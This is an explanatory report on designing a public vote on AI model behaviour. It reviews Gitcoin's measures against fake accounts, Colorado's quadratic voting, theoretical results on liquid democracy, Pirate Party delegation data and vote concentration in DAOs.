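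Many of the people who ran the fake accounts did not care which project won. They donated from several accounts because projects sometimes give free tokens to early supporters, and each account might receive some. Gitcoin noted that this distorted the subsidies as much as a deliberate attack would. A small reward for taking part in a vote on AI behaviour could attract fake accounts for the same reason, and their owners would vote at random or in whatever way was quickest.

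By 2024, Gitcoin had replaced much of this process with a model that compares an account's blockchain history with the histories of known people and known fakes. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that the model excluded 42.39% of participating accounts from the subsidy calculation, and that these accounts had given 22.55% of the money. The earlier figure of 22% was an estimate from labelled samples, while 42.39% is the share of accounts that failed a test, so the increase does not show that fakes had doubled. Gitcoin acknowledged that the model sometimes misclassified new users and people with few transactions as fakes.

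### A discount for accounts that act alike

Since late 2023, Gitcoin has also reduced the subsidy for donors who resemble one another. Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed the method and explain it in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025).

In ordinary quadratic funding, every pair of donors to a project adds to its subsidy. The new method instead uses pairs of groups, such as neighbourhoods in a city. For each pair, it counts only donors who belong to one group and not the other, so the subsidy grows when people from different groups support the same project. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated each project's supporters as a group and weighted each donor by the share of her donated money that went to that project.

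Suppose Ana and Ben each give $10 to a mapping project. Under the ordinary formula, they earn it a subsidy of $20 before scaling. Under the published version of the new one, the result depends on what else they support:

| Other donations | Subsidy for the mapping project |
|---|---|
| Ana gives $10 to a chess site, Ben $10 to a music player | $10 |
| Both give $10 to the chess site | $0 |
| Neither gives to anything else | $0 |

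The last row of the table catches crude fakes. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) gives the example of a project with 207 donations from accounts that all opened at about the same time, gave similar amounts and supported no other project. A hundred more accounts like these would add nothing under the formula in the table. Gitcoin has since modified the formula and describes such donors as having much less influence, rather than none.

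People who ran funding rounds mostly liked the change. By the time of the 2025 paper, 32 of 38 rounds had used the discount, alone or blended with the old formula. Miller and colleagues interviewed only eight volunteers who managed rounds, and were asking about their own invention. All eight thought the discount distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One objected that donors lost influence for agreeing even when they had come to the same view independently, after watching the same projects deliver round after round. The middle row of the table shows this case.

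Measures against fake accounts can also reduce subsidies to real communities. In the 2024 round, a representative of ICDevs, whose supporters came mostly from outside the Ethereum world, complained that its subsidy was among the smallest relative to donations. Gitcoin's data lead found that over 80% of the donors had passed the test for fake accounts and suggested that they had supported too narrow a range of projects. WalletX attracted the most donors and the most money in its category after a late appeal to friends, but received only the second-largest subsidy. Miller replied that newcomers who gave to only one project would probably have counted for less.

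A year later, the software project Recon ranked fifth in donations but 28th in subsidy, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). The discount was one reason for the gap. Another was that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, qualified for a subsidy. Four of those nine came from people who had supported no other project.

Gitcoin's defence in *Leveling the Field* was that the 207 donors would have been out of step with the wider community even if they had been real. That argument goes well beyond finding fakes, to judging whose support should count. Gitcoin itself advises against using the discount in close-knit groups. Its earlier article *Colluding Communities or New Markets?* observed that genuine regional communities often have many supporters with few links to other projects, which is also how clusters of fake accounts tend to look.

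In a vote on AI behaviour, the same discount would apply to people such as nurses who agree about how a model should portray nurses, or speakers of a small language who want better treatment of it, because they would tend to put their credits on the same clause and vote the same way. The discount would take away the extra weight that quadratic voting gives such groups for caring strongly.

If the rule rewards accounts with varied interests, a capable attacker could give each fake account a different set of minor votes and keep most of its credits for the clause she wants. In the vote on 25 clauses, a fake account that casts one vote on each of 19 other clauses still has 81 credits left, enough for 9 votes on its target instead of 10. The ICDevs representative found 46 nearly identical small donations from accounts that seemed to have given to about a hundred projects each. Nobody established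 who was behind them, but such donations cost little and make an account's interests look broad.

### Votes with a closed list

An organiser who already knows every voter can avoid the problem of fake accounts. Optimism, a blockchain network, used a fixed list of voters when it rewarded projects that had already proved useful. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) notes that these voters could not split their votes across many accounts, though they could still gain by trading support.

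The Colorado legislature is the best-known political case. In spring 2019, more than 100 bills with a combined cost of over $120 million were competing for $40 million, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. The year before, each Democrat in the state's House of Representatives could cast 15 equal votes, and many bills received about the same number of votes. This time, the House Democrats tried quadratic voting. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) describes a budget of 100 credits for each lawmaker.

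The vote produced a clear order, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top. But the totals reflected more than how much lawmakers cared. Bills to legalise sports betting and to change tax refunds did poorly, although they were among the most significant of the session. Chris Hansen, the representative who introduced the method, thought his colleagues had saved their credits because they expected those bills to get money anyway. Party leaders also funded some bills that had ranked low. The Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and the senator in charge, Rachel Zenzinger, thought this had led to a similar outcome with less trouble.

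Colorado lawmakers kept using quadratic voting until 2023, and Senate Republicans joined in for 2022. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, written by the foundation that supplied the software, says that each member received a personal link and that the results were anonymous and not binding. Because only listed members could vote, fake accounts were not a problem, even though real money depended on the result.

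RadicalxChange added up the credits, sent the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual ballots, so nobody could recount them. Former senator Kerry Donovan blamed the process for the failure of her 2022 bill on investigating wildfires, according to KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024). A conservative group and a resident sued, and in January 2024 the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) found that the lawmakers had broken the state's open meetings law. The judge accepted quadratic voting as lawful if they used it in the open.

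Unlike lawmakers, ordinary participants in a vote on AI behaviour do not owe the public an account of how they vote, so a secret ballot would suit them. It would also make their votes harder to buy. But they would still need a way to check that the organiser had counted their ballots correctly, and the organiser would need a reliable list of the people entitled to vote, which Colorado had from the start.

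## What theory shows about votes piling up on delegates

A reliable list of voters keeps fake accounts out, but it doesn't stop real people from handing most of their votes to the same few delegates. *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) takes the case for allowing this from the theorist Green-Armytage. Citizens who tried to learn about every issue would have time for little else, and citizens who voted without learning would produce results that are close to random or easy to sway with a simple publicity campaign. Delegated voting lets people who haven't studied a question lend their votes to people who have.

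Delegates also remain accountable to the voters they represent. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* that a chain of personal trust links each voter to whoever finally casts her vote, and that anyone along the chain can withdraw their delegation.

### When a crowd beats its best delegate

Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a correct answer, such as which of two medical warnings prevents more harm. Each is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. A simple majority is then right about 84% of the time, because other people's correct votes usually cancel out one person's mistake. If all 101 delegate to one person who is right 60% of the time, the group is right only 60% of the time. Although she is a slightly better judge than each of them, nobody can outvote her when she is wrong.

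The result changes if they spread their votes over several delegates who are each right 60% of the time and vote independently.

| Number of delegates | Votes held by each | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 60% |
| 5 | about 20 | 68% |
| 25 | about 4 | 85% |
| 51 | about 2 | 93% |

With 25 delegates, the group is about as accurate as under direct voting, and with 51 it is clearly more accurate. Delegation improves accuracy by moving votes to people who know more, but reduces it by leaving fewer independent judgements.

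Kahng and colleagues asked whether any way of delegating could provide the benefit without the risk. In their model, a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter knows some of the others and can tell which of them are better informed than she is by at least a set margin. Under a "local" rule, she uses only this information to decide whether to delegate and to whom. One such rule is to delegate to a random better-informed acquaintance, if she has one.

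They asked for two properties:

- **Positive gain:** there are groups of every large size in which the rule raises the chance of a correct decision by at least some fixed amount.
- **Do no harm:** whatever the network of acquaintances, any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule has both properties. A rule that ever helps must sometimes lead some voter to delegate. Suppose she knows ten people and considers three of them better informed. The proof constructs a large group in which thousands of voters are in her position and consider the same three people better informed. It adds many independent voters and sets everyone's accuracy so that direct voting would almost certainly succeed, but the correct votes that remain after delegation fall just short of a majority. If all three delegates are wrong, so is the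 group. When each delegate is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%, however large the group is, compared with 20% for a single delegate.

Each voter in this construction sensibly delegates only to someone who knows more than she does, but she can't see how many others have made the same choice. The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that for every local rule there is some network in which delegation does lasting harm, but not how often such networks arise. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a review of this research, concludes from this and related results that liquid democracy may be less accurate than either direct or representative democracy, although supporters present it as combining the best of both.

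### How much concentration a group can tolerate

*In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) gave a more hopeful answer. The journal version, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), shows that delegation does no harm in large groups if the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows and delegation raises the average accuracy behind the votes by at least a fixed amount.

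The reason lies in how far luck can move the count. If nobody holds more than *W* of the *n* votes, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes, a measure of how far it typically strays from its expected value, is at most

½ · √(*W*/*n*).

Suppose that after delegation the expected share of correct votes is 60%. The group then goes wrong only if the actual share falls 10 percentage points below that by chance. If the largest delegate holds 1% of the votes, the standard deviation of the share is at most 5 points, so a shortfall that large is rare. If she holds 25%, the standard deviation can be as high as 25 points.

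Berinsky and colleagues then examined three delegation habits to see whether the largest weight stays within bounds.

| Habit | Who delegates | Who receives the vote | Growth of the largest weight with *n* voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability | A random better-informed person | Slower than *n* |
| Confidence-based | Mostly the less informed | Anyone, at random | At most in proportion to log *n* |
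| General | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone, but more often the better informed | At most in proportion to log *n* |

All three habits meet both conditions with probability approaching 1 as the group grows. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because here anyone may delegate to anyone, whereas Kahng and colleagues could choose the most damaging network.

A delegate's weight can grow more slowly than *n* and still give her a great deal of power in a group of realistic size. Under upward delegation in a group of one million, a formula in the proof gives the best-informed voter an expected weight of about 1,100 votes if half the group delegates. If 90% delegate, she has about 260,000, or 26% of the total. The guarantee holds in both cases as the group grows without limit, but a public vote in which few people take part directly would look more like the second.

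Berinsky and colleagues tested delegation habits in six experiments with 168 people, in groups whose members already knew one another. Participants could answer questions on topics such as landmarks or football, or pass a whole topic to someone else in the group. They delegated a little under half of the time. The less informed delegated more often, and the better informed received more votes, which is evidence for the milder habits in the table. But in one experiment, over half of the votes went to a single participant. Unlike lobbyists, participants also had no money at stake and no reason to campaign for votes.

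The proofs assume that delegates make their mistakes independently, which Berinsky and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, studied what happens when a public report comes out after people have delegated but before the delegates vote. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Ordinary voters ignore it and are right 55% of the time either way. A few hundred delegates follow it closely, and are right 90% of the time after an accurate report but only 40% after a misleading one. The delegates average 65%, which gives voters a reason to delegate to them. However, a large public voting directly will almost always reach the right decision, while a majority of the delegates will almost always be wrong when the report is misleading, which is half the time.

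Spreading votes evenly over those delegates would not help, because they are all wrong at the same time. Gilbert and colleagues propose that voters delegate only to people who are better informed no matter which report appears. This rule is safe under conditions like those for independent voters, but it may leave voters with hardly anyone to delegate to.

### Keeping the largest weight small

An organiser could cap the number of votes a delegate may hold. Kahng and colleagues showed that a cap can restore the guarantee if a central program assigns the delegations. The program finds the voter whom the most people consider better informed, gives that voter delegations up to the cap, sets everyone involved aside and starts again with the rest. In the proof, the cap may rise with the number of voters, but only more slowly than √(log *n*), which is 2.6 for a thousand voters and 3.7 for a million.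 The program also requires information about who is better informed than whom, which no organiser of a public vote would have.

Caps are also easy to evade. A voter whose preferred delegate has reached the cap can ask how he plans to vote and copy his ballot. The delegate then has as much influence as before, but the records no longer show it. For this reason Gölz and colleagues prefer a voluntary method, in which each voter may name several delegates she would accept and an algorithm picks one of them. If Ana trusts both Carla, who already holds 40 votes, and Dan, who holds 3, the algorithm can send her vote to Dan. Using everyone's lists together, it searches among the assignments that get as many votes as possible to someone who will cast them for the one with the smallest maximum weight.

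In one theoretical model, people join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with a fixed probability, choosing at random among those already present. If newcomers name one delegate each, the largest weight, meaning the most votes held by any one delegate, grows at least as fast as some power of the number of people, *t*. If they name two, it grows no faster than log log *t*. For a million people, the square root of *t* (one such power) is 1,000, while log log *t* is about 2.6. These figures illustrate growth rates and are not predicted weights.

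In simulations, letting voters name a second possible delegate still helped limit the pile-up of votes when newcomers favoured people who were already popular, and when only some voters named a second. Letting them name a third added little. Finding the best assignment of votes to delegates can take too much computing time for a large group, but faster methods come reasonably close.

Gölz and colleagues had no data on whom real voters would name, and the method depends on voters naming different people. If 10,000 voters all list the same two celebrities, no algorithm can keep both below about 5,000 votes.

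In *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) stress that delegation also creates opportunities for bribery and other manipulation that don't exist in direct voting. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, attribute part of the problem to letting everyone see delegations as they form. This visibility draws more votes to delegates who already look popular, and it lets a briber check that voters have delegated as agreed.

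Their system encrypts all delegations until voting closes. Each voter can also rank backup delegates and fill in a ballot of her own, which counts if none of the delegates votes. In simulations based on real voting data, the share of votes lost when popular delegates dropped out fell from 26% to 3%. The system publishes everything at the end so that anyone can check the count, but this also lets a briber who pays only after the result check whether he got the votes. Li and Pournaras add that when several voters delegate to the same AI model, a single bias in that model affects all their votes.

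### Long chains and stars

Critics of liquid democracy often worry about long chains of delegates passing votes on. In *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, Grossi and Nitsche (2025) argue that such transfers limit power. Nitsche works at the Association for Interactive Democracy in Berlin and co-wrote *The Principles of LiquidFeedback*, a book about a widely studied program for delegated voting. Their model follows that program's design, so he is defending a system he has close ties to.

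In LiquidFeedback, a delegation stays in place from one question to the next, but the program suspends it whenever the person who made it votes directly. A delegate therefore rarely receives every vote that could reach him. Grossi and Nitsche calculate how many he can expect to cast when he votes.

Assume that everyone else votes directly half of the time, independently of one another. A vote from someone who delegates straight to him arrives with probability 0.5. A vote from two steps away arrives only if its owner and the person in between both stay out, which has probability 0.5², or 0.25. From distance *d* the probability is 0.5^*d*, so his expected weight is

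1 + the sum of 0.5^*d* over everyone who delegates to him, directly or through others.

In a chain of 10,000 people, each of whom delegates to the next, the expected number of votes reaching the delegate at the end is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or almost exactly 1. With his own vote, he can expect to cast about 2, although he could in principle cast all 10,001. In a star, where all 10,000 delegate straight to him, he can expect to cast 1 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,001 votes, a majority of the group's 10,001.

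The argument resolves the worry about long chains but not the worry about stars. Many real networks would fall between the two. If 100 people delegate directly to Carla and each of them has 99 delegators, her expected weight is 1 + 50 + 2,475 = 2,526, about a quarter of all votes.

The result also depends on how often people vote directly:

| Chance that a person votes directly | End of a chain of 10,000 | Centre of a star of 10,000 |
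|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,001 |
| 10% | 10 | 9,001 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,901 |

The 2025 paper's appendix states that a chain never adds more than one expected vote, but the paper's own figure of 100 votes contradicts this. A follow-up, *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026), adds the missing condition that people vote directly at least half the time. In a public vote on dozens of technical clauses, people could easily vote directly less often than that.

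An average can also hide dangerous cases. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that participation varies with the topic and with how much is at stake. On a minor clause that nobody follows, most people in a chain may stay out at the same time, and the delegate at the end would then cast far more than 2 votes. A company that wanted to change the clause would have good reason to approach that delegate.

They advise organisers to be wary of limits on passing delegated votes along. If a voter can't delegate to a friend who delegates onwards, she may delegate directly to a well-known figure instead, and the chain becomes part of a star, in which many voters delegate to the same person.

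### Questions without a correct answer

The majority example, the impossibility theorem and the results of Berinsky and of Gilbert all assume that one answer is correct. Kahng and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of a choice between two economic policies. Once people agree to judge the policies by national income in ten years, one is better than the other. The choice between two medical warnings is similar.

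People can know more or less about the workforce or the effects of stereotypes, but nobody is "right 60% of the time" about how an image model should portray a nurse and a CEO. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that delegation would make the decision better or worse. The work of Gölz and of Grossi and Nitsche still applies, because it concerns only how many votes a delegate holds.

For questions of value, it matters more whether delegates vote as their delegators would have voted. Kahng and colleagues describe a model by Green-Armytage in which each voter has a position on a line but may misjudge it when voting. Delegation can only reduce the average gap between people's positions and the votes cast for them, since a voter may know someone whose vote would match her position better than her own vote would. If every delegator finds such a person, even a super-voter does little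 harm, because a delegate who casts 5,000 votes as all 5,000 people wish does not change the result.

That match is hard to maintain across many topics. Suppose 5,000 people choose Carla for her medical knowledge and let her vote on everything they skip. They may be evenly split on image defaults, yet all their votes will go to the side she prefers. Separate delegates for separate topics would reduce this problem, but a single clause can mix questions of fact and value. A nurse may know which medical warning prevents more harm, while her delegators disagree with her about how much harm would justify making the model less helpful.

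## Delegation in use: the German Pirate Party and blockchain organisations

For years, the German Pirate Party let its members delegate their votes and recorded every vote, so researchers could compare delegates' views with those of the people who chose them. In 2010 the party adopted LiquidFeedback, the program whose design Grossi and Nitsche later modelled, to survey its members' opinions on policy. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues analysed the complete database from August 2010 to November 2013 in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). The database covers 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations.

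Each member had one vote and could delegate it on all issues, in one of 22 subject areas or on a single issue. Delegates could pass on the votes they received. Any member could propose a policy and others could add competing proposals on the same issue, so the data contain 6,517 proposals but only 3,565 issues. Members took part under pseudonyms, but the program published every vote, so they could check how their delegates voted and take their own votes back if they disagreed.

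### How far the votes piled up

The number of votes a person could cast on an issue, including their own, roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so people with ten times as many votes were about 24 times rarer. Most voters received no delegations, and only 38 people ever held more than 100.

Power also became more concentrated over time. Kling and colleagues found a rise in the Gini coefficient of delegations received, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 when one person receives them all. Mutual delegation, in which two members delegate to each other on different subjects, became less common. The network at first looked like groups of friends and later looked more like stars, with many ordinary members around each popular delegate.

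The Pirate Party members who delegated were already fairly active, although delegation is meant to help people with no time to vote. The median voter took part 8 times over the whole period, compared with 42 for those who delegated at least once and 64 for those who received a delegation.

### What super-voters could do and what they did

A delegate can hold many votes without deciding the outcome. Suppose three delegates hold 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the 10. The delegate with 5 votes can pass it with the support of either of the others, so the delegate with 4 votes has no more power than the delegate with 1. Kling and colleagues therefore measured power in three ways.

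| Kind of power | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | How often a delegate would tip the result across all the ways people might vote | Underestimated potential power |
| Potential | How often she could have decided a real vote, given how the others voted | Grew roughly in proportion to her votes |
| Exercised | How often she reversed the result of a real vote | Grew much more slowly |

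Potential and exercised power differ because a delegate may be able to change a result and choose not to. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and everyone else has cast 62 votes in favour and 28 against. A delegate with 10 votes can decide the result, because the proposal passes with 72% if she supports it and fails with 62% if she opposes it. Without her votes it would pass with 69%, so she exercises her power only by voting against.

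On average, powerful delegates reversed about a third of the results they could have reversed (a ratio of 0.34), which Kling and colleagues take as a sign of restraint. A decisive delegate can either reverse the result or leave it as it would have been without her, so a delegate who tossed a coin would reverse half. A third is lower than that, but not dramatically lower. The delegates with the most power were also slightly less inclined to use it.

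The researchers then removed all delegated votes and recounted. The result stayed the same in 84.9% of cases. In the other 15%, delegation changed the result, and the records can't show whether the change was for the better.

The theoretical measures were too low because the standard formulas assume that people are as likely to vote for a proposal as against it. But members approved about 71% of proposals, and a proposal typically needed two-thirds to pass, so many results were close to the threshold, where a block of delegated votes counts most. A formula that used members' actual approval rates predicted potential power much better.

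### Siding with the majority, or with the people who delegated

Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters, the people with many delegations, "use their power wisely". Super-voters voted with the majority more often than ordinary members did, even when the researchers calculated the majority without delegated votes. They were also more likely to approve proposals. Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters felt social pressure because everyone could see when their "no" had defeated a proposal, but did not test this.

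Delegates' approval had a large effect on the party. Members approved about 80% of proposals in their first votes, but the most experienced members approved fewer than half. When Kling and colleagues added the votes that delegates had cast for these experienced members, approval stayed near 70%. Kling and colleagues credit delegates with saving the party from a state in which hardly any proposal could pass. The same numbers could also mean that delegates approved proposals for people who would have rejected them. Experienced members may have voted themselves mainly when they disliked a proposal, in which case the two groups of votes concern different proposals and the comparison is weak evidence for either interpretation.

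Agreement with the majority also doesn't show that delegates represented the people who had chosen them. Before one member delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two random members. Kling and colleagues infer that people did not choose delegates mainly for shared political views, and that delegates had a lot of freedom. Choosing delegates this way may be reasonable if members wanted someone better informed. But on a question of values, a delegate who agrees with someone 61% of the time will cast that person's vote the wrong way about two times in five.

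After a party congress in 2011, members began to dispute whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many stopped using it, even though the super-voters were mostly siding with the majority. The dispute may not have been the only reason. Kling and colleagues counted users as inactive after 180 days without a login, and the sharp drop came 180 days after the congress, so many people had last logged in around the time of the congress. The party had used the system to prepare proposals for the congress, and some members may simply have finished what they came to do. Still, good behaviour by delegates may not be enough to keep people's trust, and Kling and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect the super-voters' restraint to last.

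### Few people delegate, and many delegates stay silent

DAOs provide far more data and often have a lot of money at stake. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. On average, holders had delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and the delegated tokens were concentrated among the most popular delegates. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones. Delegates who voted more often received more tokens, which suggests that holders did not choose delegates entirely at random.

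Delegates took part in only about 33% of votes on average, according to Hall (2025) in a Hoover Institution video on liquid democracy. The average counts anyone who has received a delegation from at least one other address, so it includes many minor delegates and doesn't show how often the biggest ones vote.

Some DAOs have built delegation hubs, websites where delegates present their positions and voting records. Hall and Miyazaki compared changes in delegation between DAOs that opened a hub and those that didn't over the same period. This removes trends that affected all DAOs alike, but a DAO might open a hub when its members were already becoming more active. In the video, Hall puts the increase in delegation at roughly 25%. If that is a relative increase, a DAO where holders had delegated 17% of tokens would reach about 21%, with most tokens still undelegated.

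In *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, a summary for the investor a16z, Hall adds that addresses with a history of voting are more likely to delegate, as in the Pirate Party. He also argues that even the most powerful delegates hold a small fraction of all tokens, and that they dominate votes largely because so many other holders don't vote. Hall advises a16z's crypto research team, and the firm has a large stake in DAO governance, but the arithmetic is sound. If only 5% of tokens are voted, a delegate with 3% of all tokens has a majority.

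Silent delegates can also block a decision that hardly anyone opposes. On the Cardano blockchain, holders of its currency, ada, delegate their voting power to registered representatives. *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*, from the vote-tracking website DRepTalk, describes a request that 129 representatives supported and five opposed. It failed in September 2026 because it needed 67% of the representatives' voting power and got 65.2%. Supporters held 2.89 billion ada and opponents held 55 million, little more than 1% of the total. Representatives who neither supported nor opposed the request held about a third, enough to defeat it. By early October, the number of representatives who had voted recently had fallen to 228, the lowest since January 2025.

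A delegate may also leave. In November 2026, EMURGO and Yoroi, two representatives with a combined 601 million ada in delegated power, announced that they would step down at the end of the month. They planned to abstain on most funding requests until then, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*. Their delegated power equalled about a fifth of the support for the failed request. People who had delegated to them would have to notice the announcement and choose someone else.

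### Who attracts delegated votes

In most DAOs a few voters hold most of the power, but delegation is only one cause. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* and found that the top ten holders had over half of the voting power in 39 of them. Holders who delegate must usually assign all their tokens to a single address. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest voters had noticeably more power among delegated votes than among direct ones. The gap was widest at Gitcoin, at 19.5%. Delegation made hardly any difference in about 40% of the DAOs that had it.

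Delegates in these DAOs generally can't pass on the votes they receive. This prevents the long chains that Grossi and Nitsche found fairly harmless, but not the star-shaped networks that worry them, in which many voters choose the same delegate. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found star-shaped networks in all the DAOs it mapped. At the naming service ENS, one delegate controlled half of the delegated power, and the most popular delegate had received delegations from 6,614 addresses. At the exchange Uniswap, it took 16 delegates to reach half.

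Messias and Ide blame part of this on the way people find delegates. Tally, a website that many DAOs use, lists delegates by voting power unless the visitor chooses another order. Those who already have the most votes appear first, attract more attention and may gain still more votes. This visibility bias is plausible, since research on online shops has found that product order affects sales. But Messias and Ide didn't compare sorted lists with random ones, and popular delegates may be popular for other reasons. If the bias is real, a delegation hub could both raise participation and concentrate votes. Hall recommends that hubs not sort delegates by voting power.

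Messias and Ide also conclude that many holders delegate to people who don't share their priorities. They matched 391 blockchain addresses to people who posted on governance forums, and used a language model to extract what each person cared about. They found five groups, including one concerned mainly with finance and another concerned mainly with governance. This shows that holders have different interests, but the study doesn't report how often delegates fail to share them. People who write on these forums are also unlikely to be typical of those who delegate.

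More worryingly, a delegate may be popular because a large investor backs them. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) followed 84 of Uniswap's leading voters from September 2020 to April 2022. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes and the top two cast 65%. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invested early and held up to 15 million votes. It also had a programme of affiliated delegates, including several student blockchain clubs. In the study's statistical model, affiliates received thousands of times more delegated votes than other delegates. The exact multiple is unreliable because many of the 84 had no delegated votes on most days, but the gap was clearly large.

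The affiliates almost always voted as the firm did. In eleven final votes in which a16z took part, an affiliate opposed it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the programme made Uniswap look decentralised while the firm kept control. Their data leave this uncertain, because leading voters with no ties to the firm agreed with one another about as often. They also cite Fritsch and colleagues, who found that powerful delegates in three DAOs usually decided as the wider community did. As in the Pirate Party, agreement may mean that delegates were following the majority, that everyone held similar views, or that most proposals were uncontroversial. None of these would protect other holders in a vote where the investor wanted something they did not.

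Token holders may be able to discipline delegates when they can tell good votes from bad ones. *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd*, a study of MakerDAO, found that delegates who cast votes it classes as correct were more likely to gain delegated tokens, and that those who cast wrong ones lost support. Delegates voted correctly more often if they owned more of MakerDAO's tokens and less often if they owned more of competitors' tokens. On Uniswap, by contrast, leading voters with larger holdings of their own attracted fewer delegated votes. Bongaerts and colleagues think holders there wanted to spread power. Those holders may have passed over the delegates with the most to lose from a bad decision.

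### Proposed fixes

Pahari and colleagues want token holders to be able to split their votes among several delegates. Of the DAOs they studied, only 0x allowed this, and it was also the only one where delegated power was not more concentrated than direct power. One DAO can't prove that splitting was the cause, but the result fits simulations by Gölz and colleagues, in which naming a second possible delegate helped limit the concentration of votes. If each person had one equal vote, they would have to split it into fractions or rely on an algorithm like the one from Gölz and colleagues.

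Messias and Ide would instead help holders find delegates who share their views. They point to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website that asks voters for their opinions and compares the answers with party positions. DRepTalk already has a similar tool for Cardano, in which visitors vote on past proposals and see which representatives voted the same way. Such tools could spread votes across more delegates if people's views differ, and they address the weak agreement that Kling and colleagues found between delegates and delegators. But past votes won't reveal much about how a delegate would vote on a new kind of question, and neither source tests whether these tools change whom people choose.

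*Delegated voting in decentralized autonomous organizations* (Weidener, Laredo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 13 studies, lists further ideas, such as limits on delegation, quadratic voting and extra voting power for people with a good reputation. DAOs have rarely adopted formal reputation systems, and the review warns that influential members could manipulate the scores.

DAOs have much more experience with lock-in periods, which require voters to keep their tokens for a set time. They are meant to stop someone from buying a large stake, passing a proposal that enriches them and selling before the price falls. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of 570 DAOs, found that the money deposited in a DAO's services tended to grow more slowly after voting power became more concentrated. In its theoretical model, the most dangerous holder has a medium-sized stake, because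 a small holder would have to buy too many tokens to win the vote and a very large one would lose too much from the damage. Weekly growth in deposits was 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher in DAOs that reward holders for locking up their tokens than in other DAOs.

Pahari and colleagues found that such a system can concentrate votes in the hands of intermediaries. On Curve, an exchange that pioneered it, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and income. Many prefer to give them to an intermediary called Convex, which locks the tokens and gives the holders a substitute they can sell at any time. The holders keep most of the income, and Convex gets the votes. Convex controls 53% of the voting power on Curve, and other intermediaries control 57% on Angle and 65% on Balancer. The locking rule kept short-term buyers from capturing these DAOs, but it also gave one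 company a majority in each. Holders chose that company because it let them earn money without waiting, not for its judgement or views.

Paying delegates might encourage them to vote and study the proposals. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) examines this idea in a theoretical model of delegates who care only about their pay and the effort they put in. If one answer looks more likely to be right from the start, no payment rule can always give delegates a strict reason to vote for what they believe. A fixed budget also limits the accuracy of large committees. The paper also examines a rule that pays delegates only when they belong to a sufficiently large winning side. Under suitable conditions, delegates work harder and decide more accurately with this rule than if they shared the money in proportion to their votes. But it can also sustain outcomes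 in which delegates vote against what they believe, because each is paid for being on the winning side.

### What carries over to a vote on AI behaviour

The amount of concentration in DAOs is a poor guide to how concentrated votes would become if everyone started with one. Before anyone delegated, tokens on Uniswap, ENS, Compound and Aave were already spread almost as unequally as possible. One rich holder can create a super-voter there, whereas a super-voter with 5,000 votes in a public consultation needs the trust of thousands of people. A consultation would also have no equivalent of the lock-in periods, since participants would have nothing to sell.

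The Pirate Party is closer to a public vote than blockchain organisations are, because each member had one vote. If delegation changed 15% of results in a vote on 25 clauses of a model specification, about four clauses would come out differently, though the true number could easily be higher or lower. Pirate Party members had chosen to join, shared a political programme and could identify themselves as members. The general public disagrees about more and has no membership list.

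Members of a party can also get to know possible delegates through its meetings and debates. Most people who vote on a model specification would have to pick strangers from a list on the organiser's website. The organiser could then influence the outcome without altering any ballots, by deciding which delegates appear first. A random order would remove that influence without any drawback, though nobody has yet measured how strong the influence is.

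The Pirate Party's openness may not carry over to a public vote on AI, which would probably use secret ballots. Kling and colleagues think that super-voters held back from using their power partly because everyone could see their votes and withdraw support at once. The organiser of an AI vote could keep ordinary ballots secret and publish only those of delegates, as parliaments often do with their members' votes. A briber could then check whether a delegate had kept a bargain, but without publication the people who delegated to her could not check how she had voted.

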